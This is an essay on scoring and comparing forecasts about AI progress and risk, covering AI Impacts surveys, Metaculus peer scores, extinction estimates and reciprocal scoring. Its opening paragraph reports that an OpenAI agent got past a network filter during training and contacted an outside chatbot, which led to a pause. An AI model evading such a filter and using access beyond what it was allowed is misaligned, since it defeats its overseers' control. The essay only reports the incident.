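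In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that let them operate tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards.

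In April 2025, AI 2027 described a pause, so forecasters could have given one a probability in advance, even if few would have guessed what would trigger it.

Whether a pause counts as a trend break depends on its length. At the recent pace, Epoch AI's index rises about half a point in two weeks and takes about 11 weeks to rise three points, which is how far new records often stray from the trend line. The August pauses were therefore too short to show up clearly in the data, even if every laboratory had stopped at once. A pause without an end date, like the one in September, could last long enough to become a trend break, though rivals that carried on could still set new records.

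Leaving out slowdowns biases the hazard-rate calculation upwards. Suppose there is a 19% chance of a break that raises the event's probability from 40% to 80%, a 19% chance of one that lowers it to 20%, and no chance of both. The total is

0.62 × 40% + 0.19 × 80% + 0.19 × 20% ≈ 44%

Counting only acceleration would give 47% instead. An acceleration adds 40 points and a slowdown takes away 20, so the two cancel, bringing the total back to 40%, only if a slowdown is twice as likely. Deadlines matter as well. A three-month pause in the autumn of 2030 would hardly affect a forecast for 2040, but it could decide one for the end of 2030.

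## Writing forecasts that can be scored and comparing the people who make them

A separate probability for a trend break helps only if someone can also grade the rest of the forecast. Most public claims about AI can't be graded. A typical example is "AI agents will do most office work soon," which almost every reader will think they understand.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

The table shows one way to turn the sentence into a forecast. The survey and all the figures are invented.

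| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | AI agents carry out more than half of the work of US office staff |
| Measure | the average share of last week's work that an agent did from start to finish, counting each task by the time it would have taken without AI |
| Source | the yearly Office Work Survey, with any corrections made by 30 June 2031 |
| Date | the survey of autumn 2030 |
| Probability | 10%, with a 90% interval of 4% to 60% for the share |
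| If the measure disappears | a named second survey decides; if that has ended too, the forecast is void; a named outsider judges unclear cases |
| Trend break | a 20% chance that the share in 2029 is at least ten points above the line through the results for 2024 to 2026; the event has a 30% chance if so and a 5% chance if not |

The verb "do" requires the largest choice, because it can refer to what AI is able to do or to what companies use it for. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of US workers, but more than half of Anthropic's staff, think AI will be capable of at least four fifths of their current work by 2030. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business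 news site Portfolio. The same person could agree with both the panel and most of Anthropic's staff, because the panel's forecast is about use and the staff's is about ability.

The forecast in the table is about use, which a survey can measure. Testing ability would require an examiner for every kind of office task. But cautious managers or privacy laws could make this forecast fail even if its author was right about what AI can do. An author who mainly cares about ability should write a second forecast about that.

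The measure replaces "most" with a number, but it introduces an error. Suppose 100 office workers have equal amounts of work. AI takes over 40 of the jobs completely and does 20% of the work in the other 60, so it does 40% + 12% = 52% of the original work. The survey reaches only people who still have office jobs, and they report 20%. The forecast would fail even though the original sentence was true. Adding official figures on office employment would correct for the lost jobs, but jobs lost to a recession could then be counted as automated.

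Naming a source prevents a later argument about which figures to trust. The forecaster then has to accept that source's mistakes, including those made by office workers who don't know how much of a report the software wrote. The date makes it possible for the forecast to be wrong, but it doesn't distinguish someone who expects the change in 2032 from someone who never expects it. Giving probabilities for 2030, 2035 and 2040 would show the difference, though readers would wait years to score the later ones.

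The interval and the probability have to agree. The author gives a 10% chance to a share above 50%, so the top of the 90% interval, which has only a 5% chance above it, must be higher than 50%. Writing down a probability also makes the sentence less forceful. If someone writes that agents "will" do most office work but can't honestly put the chance above 10%, they didn't believe what they wrote.

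The fallback rule settles in advance problems like the one the AI Digest survey had when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Voiding forecasts can still distort a forecaster's record. For example, a statistics agency might drop its question about AI agents because nearly every office uses them, and most of the voided forecasts would then be ones that were about to come true.

The last row also gives 10% overall, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Splitting the probability this way lets a scorer grade the chance of a break separately from the trend, but it makes the forecast longer, and journalists are unlikely to quote all of it.

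### Two descriptions of one milestone

Careful wording matters even when the forecasters are specialists. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks some of them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do this for every occupation. It tells both groups to ignore whether anyone will use the machines. Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* quotes the instruction for the first question: "Think feasibility, not adoption".

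The table gives the years by which the researchers' combined forecast reached 50%. The 2016 dates come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and the latest ones from Portfolio.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates are also in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could fill any occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The gap between them has shrunk in years but grown as a ratio. In 2016 the date for occupations was 2.7 times as far away as the date for tasks (122 years against 45), and in 2024 it was about four times as far (74 against 18).

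Alexander thinks the gap arose because most respondents had no settled view. Many had spent their careers on things like computer vision or robot arms and formed an opinion on the spot, so small changes in wording could have a large effect. The occupation question also came at the end of a list of particular jobs, which may have made people think of the hardest ones. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large.

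Asking for a year and asking for a probability can also produce different answers. In 2016, researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of doing a certain image-sorting task said 2020, while those asked how likely it was by 2026 said 50%.

Survey results also depend on the analyst's judgement. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Even the published date for the 2022 survey varies slightly, from 2059 in Portfolio's account to 2060 in the text that Zvi quotes.

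AI Impacts published the latest edition in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. A scorer should therefore date the forecasts to December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, rather than to the month of publication. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

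### The same questions six years apart

The surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check the forecasts. Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts and found six too early and six too late. A later analysis gave them a Brier score of about 0.21. Moving every date later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and moving every date earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29, so the group had no strong overall bias toward early or late dates.

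Always saying 50% would have earned 0.25, which makes 0.21 look poor, but the researchers weren't free to say 50% every time. They had to name the years by which each milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. If the three kinds of forecast are equally common, a perfectly calibrated group expects a score of

(0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09) / 3 ≈ 0.14

while a group whose forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes would average about 0.36 if half the events happened. The researchers were about two thirds of the way from the second figure to the first.

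AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because Alexander graded the forecasts within about a year, when every median date was still in the future and no forecast could yet have proved too early. But eight of the nine milestones fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. By Alexander's reading, each had been given less than a 10% chance of coming so soon, so calibrated forecasters should have seen about three such early arrivals at most among the 32 milestones.

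Some of the nine milestones had already happened. An AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey, though the researchers had predicted those would take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "about six years", whatever the current year is. If they always gave the same number, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The typical milestone's date moved three years later, halfway between that and no change. If he is right, the same habit could have produced both the good result in 2016 and the bad one in 2022, and the first group wasn't necessarily better informed than the second.

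### Scoring people against one another

Most pairs of forecasters answered at different times, and usually answered different questions too. Nadia, for example, forecasts only safe things, such as whether some large laboratory will release a model this quarter. She says 97%, like everyone else, and it happens. Viktor picks a hard question on which the others say 30%. He says 45%, and it happens too. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.0009 for Nadia and 0.3025 for Viktor, though she told nobody anything new and he was closer than the crowd.

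Metaculus deals with this by using a peer score, which compares each person's log score with those of the other people on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pᵢ)

Here p is the probability the person gave to what happened, and pᵢ is the probability each of the others gave. Higher scores are better, and everyone's scores on a question add up to zero. Nadia gets 0. Viktor gets 100 × (ln 0.45 − ln 0.30), or about 41, and would have got −24 if the event had not happened. His forecast doesn't change the others' part of the formula, so he still gets the best expected score by stating his true belief.

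When a forecaster updates a prediction, Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stood, so one that stood for 80 days counts four times as much as one that stood for 20. For the peer score, the days before a person's first forecast count as zero.

Suppose Viktor's question is open for 100 days. He enters 45% on the first day and never updates it. After day 80, a news report moves the other forecasters from 30% to 90%, and Nadia joins with 95%. The event happens.

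| Period | Others | Viktor's forecast and peer score | Nadia's forecast and peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 80 | 30% | 45%: +41 | none: 0 |
| Days 81 to 100 | 90% | 45%: −69 | 95%: +5 |
| Whole question | | +19 | +1 |

Nadia would rank far ahead if only their last forecasts were compared. Being right early raised Viktor's peer score, but ignoring the news lowered it. If he had followed the others to 90%, his score would have been 32.

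Because a peer score depends on who else is answering, forecasters are tempted to pick weak opponents rather than easy questions. Lifland has admitted choosing some questions because the crowd seemed wrong. A forecaster can also score well just by reading the news if others haven't updated their forecasts. If half of the others had stayed at 30% after the news report while the rest moved to 95%, someone who joined at 95% would have scored about 58 for each remaining day.

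The score doesn't measure calibration either, because someone who copies the crowd gets zero whether the crowd is very accurate or useless. Because one person's gain is always another's loss, competitors have a reason to keep good evidence to themselves. Rankings based on a short list of questions can also be unreliable. On Good Judgment Open, which compares its users with the crowd in a similar way, one experienced forecaster's rank varied from the top 0.1% to the 60th percentile between sets of questions.

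An outsider could score people like Brooks and Amodei, who make their predictions elsewhere, by comparing each prediction with a crowd forecast recorded on the same day. Yudkowsky's 16% for an Olympiad gold, compared with Metaculus's 8% at the time, would earn 100 × ln 2, or about 69 points. But only the Metaculus question specified an open-source system, so some of those points would come from the difference between the questions. Few public predictions match a crowd question more closely than this one.

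### The dispute over Metaculus's record

A forecasting platform's apparent accuracy can depend on which questions are scored. In 2023 a critic calculated that the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, and called this "near chance". Metaculus replied that the critic had used only some of the questions.

| Forecasts scored | Score | Score of an uninformed forecast | Improvement |
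|---|---|---|---|
| Community, the critic's selection of yes-or-no questions | 0.237 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Community, all 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Metaculus's own weighted combination, the same 64 questions | 0.182 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Community, 88 questions with numerical answers | 0.096 | 0.172 | 44% |

(The last row uses the bounded relative of the Brier score, and its uninformed forecast spreads the probability evenly over the whole range.)

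The full set is the fairer basis because Metaculus included every resolved question in its existing AI categories, which left it less freedom to pick a flattering sample. Its comparison with 0.25 is rather generous, though. If only 30% of the events had happened, someone who knew only that share could have said 30% every time and scored 0.21, about as well as the community. An even spread is also an easy baseline to beat on the numerical questions. Metaculus was also judging its own product, and one reader raised the conflict of interest and asked for the data and code.

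Metaculus looks weaker on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites a comparison of its forecasts with a simple formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over 1,373 questions of all kinds, but by only 0.88 over the 56 about AI. The advantage on AI is 70% as large as the overall one, though Alexander describes it as about half as large. He allows that the AI questions may have been harder.

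The mix of questions in a tournament can hide forecasters' errors. In a tournament commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, Metaculus forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out across all the questions, so the forecasts looked unbiased. A reviewer would have judged the same people too cautious from the benchmarks alone and too hopeful from the supercomputer records alone.

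On a version of the log score where higher is better, the tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Some of the gap is due to forecasters having to commit earlier, because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, while most Metaculus questions close much nearer to that time.

About 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat an even spread, and even a perfect forecaster can do so less often. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats an even spread over the 11 possible sums only two times in three. The rest of the time, the sum is one to which they correctly gave a probability below one in 11.

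### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Peer scores need an outcome, and some of the most quoted forecasts about AI won't have a usable one. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary changed the period to "this decade", which would end about six years sooner.

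*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ranking the three forecasters would be meaningless because they answered different questions.

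Survival would be weak evidence against most such forecasts. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will favour someone who said 1% over someone who said 10% by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Williams's figure is easier to test. Someone who spreads a 10% risk evenly over ten years gives about 3% to the first three. Survival until late 2029 would therefore favour that person over Williams by a factor of 0.97/0.30, or about 3.2. But any regulation before then would raise the question of whether his condition still held.

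Scoring rules also fail to reward honest forecasts of human extinction. A forecaster can be rewarded or embarrassed only if people survive, and the Brier penalty is then p², where p is the probability they gave to extinction. That penalty is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should say 0% whatever they believe.

Surveys collect more of these numbers than any other method, and wording affects them too. AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in three versions. In 2023 the median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general, but 10% when it was about people failing to control AI. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 38% to 51% of researchers, depending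 on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

In the December 2024 survey, the median for the general question rose to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. Portfolio also describes a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The results are compatible because a person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

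### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An estimate of risk can come from past cases, as with car accidents, or from a tested theory, as with an asteroid whose orbit astronomers have measured. Extinction from AI has neither, so they consider the published figures personal judgements expressed as numbers.

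They also doubt that a forecaster's record can make those judgements trustworthy. Someone who is excellent at forecasting elections may be very bad at forecasting events that have never happened, and ordinary scoring would take a very long time to detect a person who says 1% when the true probability is 0.01%. Finally, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a number nobody can check isn't such a reason.

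Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers this type of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says even rough guesses are enough to refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on some view of its dangers. The stated guesses of many informed people, she says, are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones. She agrees that the figures aren't highly reliable, and would rather people treated them as a reason for closer study than acted on the exact numbers.

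Both sides can be right, depending on the policy. Policymakers don't need a precise estimate of the risk to justify a safety test that would be worthwhile even at 0.1%, but they do need one to justify a ban that would be worthwhile only above 3%, and the surveys can't provide it.

The numbers may also be wrong by far more than a factor of ten. Researchers led by Ezra Karger gave one group of respondents the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the usual answers. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

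Grace replies that people who meant a tiny number but felt they had to give a whole percentage would have said 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest, though she knows of only one study with this result. Her first point is good, but it assumes that people had a number in mind before they heard the question. If they made one up on the spot, as Alexander suspects, neither 5% nor 1 in 20 million is their real opinion.

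Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related complaint, that AI Impacts' framing of the question encourages alarming answers. Grace notes that half of the respondents were asked about everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction, and that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey reached its final page. Sceptics are therefore unlikely to have left in large numbers, but her figures don't measure how the wording affected the people who stayed.

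### Reciprocal scoring

In 2021, Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts, even those about 2100, without waiting for the outcome. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately on the same question, and each person's score depends on how close they come to the other group's median. A forecaster who thinks the other group is competent and has the same evidence can do no better than to work out the true answer, because the other group will be trying to do the same.

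The method rewards dishonest forecasts when a forecaster expects the other group to be mistaken. For example, a forecaster might believe that the risk is 20% but expect the other group's median to be 3%. If the penalty is the squared gap in percentage points, the forecaster would expect a penalty of 17² = 289 for reporting 20% and none for reporting 3%. The method therefore penalizes people for using evidence that the others lack or reject, which is the evidence an outsider would most like to hear. Two groups with the same bias will also give each other excellent scores.

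The Forecasting Research Institute's question about which scenario its panelists will choose in 2030 has a similar weakness. The vote will settle the question, but an expert who forecasts the vote well will have shown an understanding of the panel, and the panel may be wrong about AI.

It may be easy to match other people's opinions without knowing anything about the risk, as language models' answers illustrate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' general question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question in 2023, that range was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls and other human writing, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar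 sources. The typical model would have earned a perfect score under reciprocal scoring against the researchers of December 2024, whose median was also 10%.
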